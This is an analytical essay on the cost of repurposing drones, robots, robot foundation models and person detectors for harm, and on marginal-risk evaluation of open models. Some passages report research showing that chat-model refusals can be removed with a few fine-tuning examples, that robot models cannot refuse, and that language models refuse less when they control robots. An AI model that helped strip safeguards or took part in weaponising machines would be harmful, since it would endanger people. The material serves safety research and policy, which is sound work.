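The arming of flying drones is much better documented than the arming of ground robots. Ukrainian units have armed some of the small wheeled or tracked robots they use to carry supplies and bring back the wounded, but it is harder to establish how many hours and how much money this took.

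Arming a ground robot probably involves different difficulties from arming a drone. A robot that can carry a wounded adult can carry at least 70 kg, 35 times the search drone's allowance, so weight limits its payload much less. Reaching a target is harder, because the robot has to cross mud, craters and wire, and a hill can block its radio signal, whereas a drone in the air meets few obstacles. Autonomy may therefore account for more of the effort on the ground than in the air.

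Makers of ground robots evidently expect people to try to arm the machines. Righetti and Boulanin mention an open letter in which Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robotics organisations called for regulation of armed general-purpose robots. They also note that ROS, an open-source toolkit intended for civilian robots, now has a military counterpart, ROS-M.

### Where the money and time went

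| | Predator | Islamic State | June 2025 attack | Guidance modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What existed | Military surveillance drone | Shop-bought quadcopters | Cheap FPV drones, free autopilot | Piloted FPV drones, public AI models |
| What was added | Missile, aiming, long-distance control | Release of small munitions | Payload, hidden transport, long-distance control | Steering to a chosen target |
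| Who did it | Air Force office and contractors | Armed group holding cities and factories | State security service | Companies, with wartime data |
| Time | 8 months to a live shot, 15 to a strike | At least a year of planning | 18 months | About 2 years to mass production |
| Known cost | $3 million granted; drones, missiles and crews extra | No reliable total | Up to $351,000 for drones; operation unpriced | About $100 a copy; development unpriced |
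| Result | One vehicle and a couple of men in the first strike | 60 to 100 or more attacks a month at the peak | 12 aircraft destroyed | Two to five times as many hits |
| Who chose the target | Crew | Pilot | Planners and pilots | Pilot |

People chose the targets in every column. The known prices mostly cover equipment, and nearly all of them exclude labour, planning and anything the converter already owned.

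### Is the technology already cheap enough?

In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that open-source AI and small onboard processors already make it possible to turn a camera drone into a weapon that finds its own targets. He expects the software to spread everywhere once somebody has adapted it, with no practical way to stop it. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, thinks the parts already exist and only need to be fitted together. He also considers them cheap, citing a price of about $500 for a guidance module.

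Choussat's most important point is that some attackers can accept a lower standard of performance than an army can. Armies still use human pilots largely because software can't reliably tell a camouflaged friend from an enemy. An attacker who doesn't care whom he hits doesn't need that ability, so conversion is easier for him than for an army. This is a good argument, and it means that experience in Ukraine could lead us to overestimate the difficulty for such an attacker.

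Choussat's price for the complete system is much less certain. He acknowledges that drones which can search a building for people typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, but he expects a disposable version to cost only thousands, now or within a few years, because it could do without the better sensors and computing. The $500 module is weak evidence for this forecast, because it follows a target the pilot has picked, which is easier than searching a building.

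Borsari makes the best case for the other reading, concluding that the June 2025 attack depended on planning, creativity and deception and did not require advanced hardware. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS analysis of the attack, similarly credits organisation, reconnaissance and logistics. Stratfor, responding to Rassler's study, identifies the difficulty of obtaining or making munitions as the limiting factor for groups without an army's support. RANE (2017) adds that the Islamic State could do things in its own territory that it might not manage elsewhere.

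Countermeasures increase the resources an attacker needs, by an amount that keeps changing. Moreland points out that nets and machine guns, both old technologies, stop many drones. Even Choussat accepts that 75 per cent of some types never reach their targets. If one in four gets through, an attacker needs on average four drones, four payloads and four flights for each arrival. Better software reduces only the losses from jamming or poor steering.

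The record so far supports Borsari and Bondar's view. Arming the Predator took 15 months, even though it needed no new autonomy to choose targets. The Islamic State's drone campaign collapsed while the drones it used were still widely on sale, and Ukraine increased its drone output 900-fold with software that had been free all along.

None of this refutes Russell, who worries mainly about the number of weapons. He expects a few home-made autonomous weapons to differ little from a few remotely piloted ones, and doubts that anyone can prevent either. But a small group can fly only as many piloted drones at once as it has pilots, and autonomous drones would remove that limit. Borsari's side of the argument relies partly on the cost of trained crews, which now looks separate from autonomy but which cheap autonomy could reduce. No case in the table tests this, because people chose the targets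 in all of them.

Russell and his critics are also closer on policy than they first appear. Russell thinks the software can't be contained, so he wants governments to control the machines. He proposes that makers of civilian drones check their customers and build in geofences and hardware kill switches, and that intelligence agencies watch for anyone collecting parts in bulk. These measures make sense only if an attacker with free software still has trouble getting thousands of drones. They would be stricter than export lists, whose thresholds are based on minutes of flight and not on how many drones a buyer already has.

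The search drone would in some ways be a better starting point than the Islamic State's quadcopters, because it can already find people in the dark and fly beyond its operator's sight. Anyone converting it would still need a munition, a practised crew and a way past any defences around the target.

### Failures that nobody wrote down

Most of these figures come from people with a reason to distort them. The SBU's count of aircraft was about double the American count. The makers of guidance modules publish hit rates for their own products. The CSIS figure of 70 to 80 per cent appears in several outlets, but it comes from a single report.

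The Islamic State's record is the least reliable. Waters (2018), in *Killer toys*, collected the group's own footage of more than 200 drone attacks in 2017 and warns that the group left out its failures. Rassler's monthly count draws partly on earlier work by Waters, so the two aren't independent, and they don't match well. Rassler's 60 to 100 attacks a month from February to June would add up to 300 to 500, so the group either withheld much of its footage or didn't keep up that pace.

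Failed conversions are even harder to find, because someone who gives up before the drone flies leaves no public record. The US military's failures are documented because governments keep files. Air & Space Magazine recounts how the military tried to arm drones several times from the First World War onwards, and launched a missile from one in 1971, without putting the result into service. Moreland lists a failed attempt to kill Venezuela's president with two drones in 2018 and an apparent attempt to attack a Pennsylvania electrical substation in 2020, both of which became public because the drones took off.

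Suppose 100 groups try to arm a drone and ten succeed. If the press reports eight of the successes and five of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 62 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent. Each success still shows what is possible, but the missing failures make it hard to say how likely another group is to succeed, or how much groups typically spend before giving up.

Some useful records probably exist. The Islamic State's flight forms had a space for comments after each mission, but the collection that Rassler describes contained only two completed drone reports. A few hundred would show how often the drones failed and why. Ukraine awards units points, which they can spend on drones, for confirmed strikes, so its officials should be able to compare hits per launch with and without a module. The fairest comparison would have the same crews fly drones with and without the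 module in random order during the same weeks, because otherwise the best crews may get the best equipment.

Court files could do the same for small groups. Much of what Rassler knows about the Islamic State's purchases comes from evidence in an American terrorism trial, and files on failed plots might show whether the plotters got stuck on the software, the munition or the flying. Righetti and Boulanin want a professional body to track real cases of misuse in robotics, perhaps through a committee of the engineering association IEEE. To show which part of a conversion takes the most time or money, its records would have to include the hours and money spent on each function, and cover abandoned attempts as well as attacks that made the news.

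## Whether results from language models carry over to drones and robots

Most measurements of how much data and money it takes to retrain a model come from language models. Undoing a chat model's safeguards took as little as ten examples and $0.20. A drone, unlike a chat model, also has to stay in the air, so an evaluator who wants to apply such figures to the search drone needs some reason to think that it can learn a new task with about as little data and money.

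One reason to expect results to carry over is that developers now build many robot models from language models. To make a vision-language-action model (VLA), they take a model that already handles text and pictures and train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering a robot through a task. The VLA then receives camera images and an instruction and returns movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model with roughly 5 billion parameters, most of which come from Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. Someone who has fine-tuned a chat model therefore already knows much of the procedure, and older VLAs such as π0 and OpenVLA are free to download. Righetti and Boulanin warn that open models that work across many robot bodies are becoming "misuse-ready" because each new use takes less engineering.

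Results from language models may not carry over to drones and robots because physical action adds obstacles. Any computer can display text, but the movements a vision-language-action (VLA) model produces have to suit particular motors and cameras. Training text is also plentiful, whereas someone has to record each robot demonstration in the physical world. A chat model can simply try again after a wrong answer, but a robot that makes a wrong movement may break itself. These obstacles affect defenders too. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that safety training is harder for robots because physical trials are expensive and unsafe ones can do damage.

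Many robots also have no refusals to remove. The search drone's detector marks whoever it recognises, and its autopilot flies wherever the operator sends it. In terms of the distinction between willing and able, these systems are already willing, so the results showing that a chat model's refusals can be removed with little effort have no counterpart here. The important measure for these systems is how much effort it takes to make them able to cause harm.

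### What robots needed to learn something new

Researchers often adapt robot models to harmless tasks, and their figures give a fair idea of how much effort a harmful adaptation would take. The table draws on Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025), *LAP* (2026), the π0.7 study, and *π, But Make It Fly*, in which Tucker, Sun and colleagues (2026) moved a model from robot arms to a drone.

| Change | Study | New data | Result |
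|---|---|---|---|
| Eight short tasks, same robot | *Gemini Robotics* | Up to 100 demonstrations each, or 15 minutes to 1 hour | Over 70 per cent success on seven |
| Six long tasks, same robot | *Gemini Robotics* | 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations each | 79 per cent success on average |
| New arm | *LAP* | 20 demonstrations | About 50 per cent progress through the task |
| From arm to drone, moving a soft toy into a bin | Tucker and colleagues | 270 demonstrations, including navigation | 10 of 20 flights |
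| Folding a T-shirt on a robot with no laundry training | Ai and colleagues | None | Level with expert operators' first attempts |

A hobbyist could easily record an hour of demonstrations. The long tasks, such as packing a lunch box, needed at least 20 times as many. When the Google team trained the same kind of model on the same demonstrations without the earlier general training, it failed every time. But on the simpler of these tasks, a small model trained from scratch on one task did about as well as the adapted general model, so starting from the general model helped little.

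Demonstrations may be getting easier to collect. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) reports that steering a robot through 1,200 demonstrations took 18 hours, or 54 seconds each. For a different robot, people recorded 300 demonstrations with a handheld gripper in 1.2 hours, or about 14 seconds each, without needing the robot. The tasks differed, so the times aren't directly comparable, but the handheld method weakens the argument that an attacker must own the robot while collecting data.

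Computing costs vary more between models than between tasks. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a set of simulated tasks took less than 5 chip-hours for its own model, about 34 for π0 and over 300 for OpenVLA. At $4 an hour, the rate used earlier for a faster chip, these runs would cost less than $20, about $136 and over $1,200. In *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025), fine-tuning a version of OpenVLA for a soft, flexible robot took about 56 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, which would cost about $224 at the same rate. These costs are higher than for most of the text results, but much lower than the cost of a research robot.

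The drone in the table shows where the physical objections apply. π0 had learned only from robot arms on stable bases. After ordinary fine-tuning, the drone picked up the toy in 10 of 20 flights but never got it into the bin. Tucker and colleagues found that the model's ability to recognise things transferred well but its control of movement did not, a difference they call a "dynamics gap". With smoother execution and a correction for the toy's weight, the drone completed the task in 10 of 20 flights. Even then, it relied on a motion-capture system to track its position, which would not be available on a hillside.

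Small changes to the task also made the drone fail more often. It completed 4 of 10 attempts when a sandwich replaced the toy, 1 of 10 with a box, and none with a bag of crisps. When the researchers moved a gate that the drone had learned to fly through, it got through in 2 of 15 attempts. An evaluator who tested only the original toy and gate would have greatly overestimated what the drone had learned from the 270 demonstrations.

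The dynamics gap is a smaller obstacle for the search drone than for that experiment. The drone's autopilot keeps it level and tracks its position, so someone who leaves the autopilot unchanged doesn't have to teach a general model to fly. The gap matters more when the machine has to touch or carry things in a new way.

### When the language model drives the robot

Some general models can now control a robot without any robot training. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra moved simulated arms by choosing where each gripper should go. Astra completed an average of 22 per cent of attempts across 42 tasks, more than any of 40 published robot models on the same benchmark. The older GPT-5.5 completed less than 1 per cent. Astra was good at tasks that depended on understanding an instruction, but completed only 4 per cent of attempts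 at tasks that needed precision. In tests on real arms, its unsafe movements damaged equipment.

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tested nine such models on real robot arms. The best earned 45 to 48 per cent of the available points, mostly for partial progress, and seldom finished a task within the limit of 40 actions. Between July and October 2026, the best score doubled about every 54 days. Scores on this test can double only about once more before reaching 100 per cent, but the improvement so far already makes any estimate from the summer of 2026 look out of date.

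Adapting these models requires no demonstrations, and the main cost is the fee for using them. The best ones still run only on their developers' machines, so the developers can cut off customers who misuse them.

### Person detectors on unfamiliar ground

The search drone's detector is a much simpler model than a VLA, and the public datasets for training such detectors are small. HERIDAL, a collection of aerial photographs for mountain rescue, has 1,546 training images, according to *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection* (2021). *A lightweight and accurate YOLO-like network for small target detection* (2022) reports that SARD, a similar collection, has 1,980 images from a 35-minute video, with 6,525 labelled people. At a minute an image, one person could label SARD in 33 hours.

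The skill and equipment needed are modest too. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), who list a high school as their affiliation in *AegisBench*, fine-tuned three kinds of detector on both collections using one consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

Getting a detector to work in a new place is harder. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, trained a standard detector on some HERIDAL locations and tested it on others. They tuned it to raise one false alarm per image at a separate location. At the test locations it raised 1.7 to 3.1 false alarms per image, depending on the run, and found 53 to 59 per cent of the people.

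In the researchers' footage, from a site and camera new to the detector, the detector ranked a person in red walking on bright gravel among its top 16 detections in up to 92 per cent of frames filmed from 117 metres up. The figure was never above 7.5 per cent for a person in dull clothing who kept still, whether lying in the open, sitting by a tree or half under its branches. The researchers filmed only one or two people at one site, but people who hide would presumably be at least as hard to find.

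Darkness impaired detection more. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detectors found nobody in artificially darkened images at the most severe level, and 2 of 759 people in 300 real night photographs. Retraining on mildly darkened images somewhat improved detection at the most severe level but not in the real photographs. The search drone's thermal camera avoids much of this problem. Venkat and Anjali's standard detector found 54.5 per cent of people in thermal recordings held back from training.

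The usual way to make a detector work in a new place is to train it on more data. *FlyPose* (2026) started with pictures from around one Chinese city and added 66,849 images from eight other collections so that its person detector would work elsewhere. Labelling that many images at a minute each would take over 1,100 hours, but other researchers had already labelled and released them. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) used AI-generated images of the new region and raised vehicle-detection accuracy by 4 to 23 per cent over a detector trained only on the original region.

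These studies report the size of their whole datasets, not the smallest amount of data that would have worked. An evaluator would want a curve showing how accuracy rises with each hundred labelled images from a new hillside or of a new kind of object. Nobody seems to have published such a curve for search-and-rescue detectors, so we have no measured results to replace the invented ones for deer.

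### Robots that never learned to refuse

VLAs inherit a good deal of knowledge from language models, but the evidence so far suggests that they inherit little of their caution. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) gave a VLA called π0.5 ordinary kitchen tasks in simulation, each with a reason. It completed 97 per cent of tasks when the reasons were harmless and 95 to 97 per cent of the same tasks when they were harmful. The VLAs in the study "cannot refuse: they output only actions".

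Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct safety test after retraining, in *HazardArena*. They fine-tuned four robot models on 1,000 demonstrations, all of harmless tasks, then tested them on pairs of tasks that needed the same movements but differed in whether the result was dangerous, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. In simulation, as the models got better at the harmless tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. On a real arm, with a mannequin in place of the baby, π0 completed 46.0 per cent of the harmless tasks and 39.6 per cent of the dangerous ones.

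The six-point gap shouldn't be read as caution. In simulation, Chen and colleagues also recorded whether a robot reached the point where harm was imminent. π0 reached it in 61 per cent of dangerous tasks and completed 33 per cent. Many of the failures were dropped objects and missed targets.

However, a robot can be trained to refuse. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot approached a dangerous task and then withdrew, the real arm's completion rate for dangerous tasks fell to 0.4 per cent, and its performance on harmless tasks didn't decline. The training worked less well in simulation where the safe and unsafe versions of a task looked and sounded alike.

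Nobody appears to have published a test of whether such refusals survive retraining. They may not, because *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) notes that safeguards in chat models can collapse after as few as 100 harmless training examples. An ordinary customer might use about 100 demonstrations to teach a robot a new chore, but a demonstration contains far more data than a chat example, so the two numbers may not be comparable.

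Language models refuse far fewer dangerous requests when they control a robot directly than when they answer in text. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) asked seven current models to carry out five dangerous tasks. The models refused 73 per cent of the requests in text and 18 to 25 per cent when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real robot, models that chose the gripper's position refused 18 per cent of 612 trials, and those that set each joint's angle refused 41 per cent of 252. Four of the five tasks were dangerous only if the model recognised an object and worked out what would happen to it, so some of the difference comes from failures to recognise objects. But even with a list of the objects, the models refused far less often when controlling the robot than in text.

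None of this involved retraining. A laboratory would overestimate the protection if it measured how much work it takes to remove a model's refusals in chat and assumed that someone misusing a robot would have to do the same work.

### Military models, built and announced

Armies have adapted general models too, but mostly for work with text. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army, had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could answer military questions. They tested the model, which they called ChatBIT, but their paper didn't say whether anyone had put it into service. ChatBIT shows that military researchers could adapt a downloaded language model for military use, but it is weak evidence about making a robot act.

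In February 2025 the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that it said could carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 km/h. According to TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025), a republished Reuters investigation, the vehicle was "powered by DeepSeek", a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. The unveiling shows that the vehicle exists, but not how well it drives or how much of the driving a language model does.

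Most of the other evidence consists of requests and plans. Taiwan News reports that about a dozen tenders from PLA-linked organisations mentioned DeepSeek in 2025, but a tender shows only what a buyer wants. DroneXL (2025) reports that Beihang University applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft, but an inventor can patent a method without fielding it. In a Jamestown Foundation report, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) conclude from procurement documents that the PLA is adopting DeepSeek. They describe Chinese experts who envision it throughout the command system, but add that some powerful Chinese institutions remain sceptical. Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders behind the report, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

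These accounts show that armies want general models in their machines, which few people doubted, but none gives the hours or money that an adaptation took.

### An experiment that would settle it

The existing results are hard to compare because one team measures the effort needed to remove refusals from text models and another measures the effort needed to teach skills to robots. A single team could measure both in the same units with a harmless task. It should preregister the experiment by publishing the tasks, budgets and pass marks before collecting data. Venkat and Anjali did something similar when they wrote down their main evaluations in advance and marked later analyses as exploratory.

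The team would start with a downloadable robot model and teach it an arbitrary rule, such as never putting anything in the red tray, using Chen and colleagues' method of mixing in demonstrations of withdrawal. A second group, which hadn't helped build the safeguard, would then fine-tune the model to use the red tray again, to measure willingness. Separately, the group would fine-tune it to do something it can't yet do, such as hang a mug on a hook, to measure ability. The group would try each kind of training with 0, 20, 100, 300 and 1,000 demonstrations. It would repeat the tray training on a copy that never learned the rule, and the mug training on a model with random weights.

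A third group would teach a language model an equally arbitrary rule, such as never naming a colour, and a new skill, such as translating into an invented code. It would then make the same two kinds of change in text. All the groups would record labour, computing and equipment separately, along with the total cost in dollars. The team might declare in advance that text results carry over if the changes cost up to three times as much on the robot as in text, carry over badly if they cost between three and ten times as much, and don't carry over if they cost more than that.

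With 20 trials, a true success rate of 70 per cent could easily appear as anything from 50 to 90 per cent. With 100 trials, the range narrows to about 61 to 79 per cent. Five budgets, two purposes and two starting models make 20 combinations, which require 2,000 trials at 100 each. At two minutes a trial, these take 67 hours of robot time. Repeating every training run three times, to see how much the results vary by chance, raises the total to 200 hours, or five working weeks.

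The robot would have to be tested with trays, mugs and rooms that weren't in its training data. Training examples can easily end up in a test set by mistake. In one public version of HERIDAL, Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. The graders should also record whether the robot tried separately from whether it succeeded, because a robot that reaches for the red tray and drops the block has shown a lack of skill rather than a refusal.

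The team should then repeat the experiment on a small drone in a netted room, with a forbidden landing mat in place of the tray and a new flight pattern in place of the mug. If the arm's costs match the text model's but the drone's don't, the difficulty comes from flight rather than from robots in general. The total cost should include broken propellers and bent grippers, which would not show up in an experiment on text.

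## Whether to judge the cost itself or the difference the system makes

Suppose a hobbyist can retrain the search drone's detector for $300 and two weekends of work. The company could accept that figure and still argue for publishing the detector, because the hobbyist could retrain a free general-purpose detector for about the same price. A critic could answer that a $300 tool for stalkers is worrying no matter who supplies it. Both accept the measurement, but the critic is judging the repurposing cost itself, while the company is judging marginal risk, the risk that its detector adds to what people could already do.

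### Subtracting one cost from another

Let C(0, H, q) be the least it takes to reach standard q on harmful task H using anything available except system S. The system's contribution is then

contribution = C(0, H, q) − C(S, H, q)

If the result is negative, an attacker would use the alternatives instead of S, so the contribution of S counts as zero. Money, time and skill each need a separate subtraction, because a system can save an attacker years but cost more money.

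Two hypothetical systems show how much the two ways of judging can differ. One is a detector like the search drone's. The other is a survey submarine that can navigate for weeks without surfacing, and whose maker is considering publishing the designs.

| | Detector | Survey submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful task | Finding parked lorries to rob | Carrying drugs past a coastguard |
| Cost with the system | $30 and 10 hours | $2 million and 18 months |
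| Cost without it | $30 and 10 hours, using a free detector | $10 million and 7 years |
| Contribution | Nothing | $8 million and 5½ years |

An evaluator who looked only at the cost of conversion would withhold the detector and publish the submarine designs, even though withholding the detector wouldn't hinder any thief and publishing the designs could save a smuggling ring more than five years.

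The risk depends on how many attackers have budgets between the two costs, so a larger saving doesn't always mean a larger risk. A ring with $5 million can build the submarine only if it has the designs. A ring with $50 million could manage without them, and one with $500,000 can't do it either way. Cutting the cost of a task from $1 billion to $500 million might bring in one more government, while cutting it from $500 to $100 might bring in thousands of teenagers. An evaluator therefore has to report both costs, since the difference alone doesn't show who can newly afford the task.

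Both costs are also hard to measure. Successful attempts give only upper limits on each cost, so the difference between those limits may be higher or lower than the true difference. If a cleverer team could build the submarine from scratch for $3 million, the designs save $1 million, not $8 million. Evaluators who work hard on the conversion and little on the alternatives will tend to exaggerate what a system adds. A company that wants to publish is tempted to do the opposite.

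### Foreign availability

Export officials make the same comparison, which they call "foreign availability". If a buyer can get an equivalent item abroad, refusing a licence loses the home company an order without denying the buyer anything.

BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* applies to items that the United States controls for national-security reasons. An item counts as available abroad if the country in question can obtain a comparable one from a non-American source in sufficient quantity to make the American control ineffective. "Comparable" covers function, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control. An exporter can submit foreign catalogues, photographs or eyewitness statements as evidence, and the Commerce Secretary then has four months to decide. After a positive finding, the Secretary normally lifts the control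 or approves the licence. The President can override the finding on national-security grounds, but must then negotiate with the foreign governments concerned to cut off the supply, which in the notation above means trying to raise C(0, H, q).

The quantity test is designed for armies. For a list of "controlled countries", a quantity is sufficient if it meets the country's military needs. If such a country's army wants 5,000 search drones and foreign makers can supply only 500, the American control stands, even though anyone in the country could easily buy one drone, which is all that a gang robbing migrants needs. The test means very little for a downloadable model, because one published copy can supply everyone.

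Exporters seem to use the procedure rarely. In an undated paperwork estimate, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, BIS estimates that two respondents will spend 255 hours each, or more than six working weeks. The list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004.

In 2008 an advisory committee certified that uncooled thermal cameras were widely available in China, which obliged BIS to open a 90-day study. In 2009 BIS stopped requiring licences to export certain thermal cameras to 36 destinations, partly because of the cameras' "emerging availability" around the world. We can't infer the study's findings from this rule, because the study was about supply in China and the rule was about exports to those 36 destinations.

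Foreign availability was also a main argument for easing the drone controls in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security cited "broad foreign availability" of drones that fly for less than an hour, but its explanation of the rule named no foreign drone and gave no production figures. In August, according to DLA Piper, part of the bureau's case was its finding that the controls were ineffective because the know-how behind drones that can fly for an hour or more had spread around the world through university courses and open-source communities.

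That finding is weaker than one about drones on sale, because a country whose students can design a two-hour drone may still be unable to build a thousand of them. A finding about 60 minutes also doesn't justify a new threshold of three hours. Fox reports the more direct argument that drones meeting the old thresholds were readily available on the world market. This is easy to believe for the search drone, given how much of that market one Chinese company supplies. The bureau was also right to make an exception for drones carrying sensitive parts, which may be much harder to replace than the airframe.

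### The same comparison for open-weight models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns the comparison into six steps for judging open-weight models and applies them to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
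| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools | Photoshop, then face-swapping software |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove the images |
| Evidence of added risk | No known successful use of open-weight models | Vast numbers of images, with documented harm |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the models too | Hard to stop the models, easier to stop versions made for this purpose |
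| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |
| **Added risk** | **Low** | **Considerable** |

The two steps on defence account for how much defenders improve, which a subtraction of costs leaves out. An attack can become cheaper and still fail more often if defenders improve faster than attackers.

The images show why the difference in skill should be measured separately from the difference in price. People could already make them with Photoshop, and a bot using older techniques had made more than 100,000. Open-weight models made it possible to fine-tune on a particular person, after which someone with no skill could use the fine-tuned model. An evaluator who compared only software prices would have missed most of the difference these models made.

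The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. A downloadable model has since produced working attacks on the Firefox browser, so the rating is now a poor guide. Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumption, so later readers can see what has changed. They also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found six incomplete. In their view, the omissions didn't make the studies wrong, but none of the six could show on its own that open-weight models had added risk.

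NTIA, the agency that advises the US President on telecommunications, used marginal risk in a July 2024 report. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded three others: the risk from closed models, the risk from other technologies such as search engines and smaller models, and the risk from open-weight models already released. In effect, this takes the smallest of the three differences. A model that helped an attacker far more than a search engine did, but no more than a closed model did, would add no marginal risk.

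NTIA said the comparison was meant to avoid treating open-weight models more strictly than equally risky alternatives. It did not think the existence of unsafe systems made it wise to release another. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, and warned that evidence of a danger might emerge only after someone had released the dangerous model.

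In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-commissioned review of the science, described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness. The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), still presents marginal risk as one approach, but calls it complex in practice and warns that small increases in risk can add up.

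Companies have used the comparison too. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both compared their models with existing open-weight ones before publishing the weights. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and at least two of those frameworks relied on the comparison. Under Meta's, from February 2025, a model reached the highest level of risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that matched what was already available would not qualify. OpenAI's, from April 2025, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the minimum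 it sets drops if the competitor weakens its safeguards.

### Ten steps of 20 per cent

If evaluators compare each release with the one before, a long series of small steps can make a harmful task far cheaper without evaluators flagging any of them. Suppose a task costs an attacker $1 million at the start, and evaluators flag any release that cuts the cost by 25 per cent or more compared with the best alternative at the time. If each release cuts it by 20 per cent, they will flag none of them, however low the cost eventually falls.

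| Release | Cost before | Cost after | Cut by this release | Cut since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | $800,000 | $640,000 | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | $640,000 | $512,000 | 20% | 49% |
| 4 | $512,000 | $410,000 | 20% | 59% |
| 7 | $262,000 | $210,000 | 20% | 79% |
| 10 | $134,000 | $107,000 | 20% | 89% |

After 20 releases the task costs about $11,500, and no evaluator has flagged anything. Each evaluator judged its own release correctly. If the seventh developer had not released its model, attackers would have used the sixth and paid $262,000 instead of $210,000. But it is a mistake to conclude that the whole series is acceptable because each release makes little difference.

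This can also happen in one step. Suppose two companies are each about to publish a model that cuts the cost from $1 million to $100,000. Each can argue that its own model adds nothing because the other's will soon be available anyway. If both publish, the cost falls by 90 per cent, but neither company's assessment includes that fall. NTIA's first condition has a similar gap, because a danger that grows equally in open and closed models never counts as marginal.

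### Three remedies and what they cost

Evaluators could compare every release with what was available on a fixed date. If they allow a total cut of 50 per cent, the fourth release in the table is the first to fail, although it did no more than any of the first three. After that, the rule blocks every release, even one that gives attackers no additional help. The baseline also gets harder to measure over time. An evaluator in 2030 would have to work out what somebody could have done with the tools of 2024, while ignoring everything learned since.

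Another option is an absolute ceiling on risk, such as a ban on publishing any system that brings the cost of the task below $500,000, whatever else is available. This would also stop the fourth release, and evaluators wouldn't have to estimate C(0, H, q). But they would have to show that the conversion costs at least $500,000, and a failed attempt can't prove that. The ban would also block the lorry-finding detector for no benefit. If a foreign developer ignored the ban, the companies that obeyed it would lose customers without hindering attackers. Much the same complaint led to the 2026 drone rules.

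A cumulative account would charge each release for its own step and stop releases when the total reached a limit. Percentage cuts multiply, so the account has to add logarithms:

charge = ln(cost before ÷ cost after)

If the limit is a halving of the original cost, the total allowance is ln 2, or 0.693. A release that cuts the cost by 20 per cent is charged 0.223, so three such releases use 0.669, and the fourth can then cut the cost by only about 2 per cent. Unlike the fixed baseline, this method lets a release that adds nothing go ahead, because its charge is zero. But it is unfair to latecomers, since the first three developers use up nearly all the allowance. Somebody would also have to measure every release on the same task, including releases from countries that don't want to take part in the scheme.

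Export law includes a small version of this kind of running total. An exporter who has been refused a licence can ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to approve that particular sale because comparable goods are available abroad, but under the rules, the procedure isn't meant to remove a control "by incrementally providing" amounts that together would be sufficient. BIS can add up the amounts because it receives all the applications, but no comparable office does this for AI models.

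The cumulative account seems the best of the three in principle, and the hardest to set up. A single company could more simply publish two figures for each release, without waiting for a regulator. The first would show how much the release lowers the cost of misuse compared with the best existing alternative, and the second how much that cost has fallen since a fixed date. The company could use the first to decide whether withholding the model would do any good. The police, hospitals and software firms could use the second to judge how much their defences need to improve, even when withholding one more model would be pointless.

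### Whether attackers switch

People who favour the marginal comparison expect attackers who can't get a system to use a substitute. This can be tested when a website removes a model or a manufacturer stops selling a drone. Suppose 200 people a month were misusing the system, and after its removal 150 of them do the same harm with something else. The removal stopped the other 50, so the system was adding to the total harm. If 198 carry on, it was adding almost nothing. Misuse might have been falling anyway, so the test also needs a similar system that stayed available for comparison.

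This wouldn't settle the argument about small steps, since both sides expect attackers to fall back on the sixth release when the seventh is missing. To settle it, evaluators would have to repeat one harmful task every year, with the same kind of attacker and whatever tools were available that year. If the cost fell by 90 per cent over several years in which nobody had flagged a release, people who rely on the marginal comparison would have to accept that it had missed something important.

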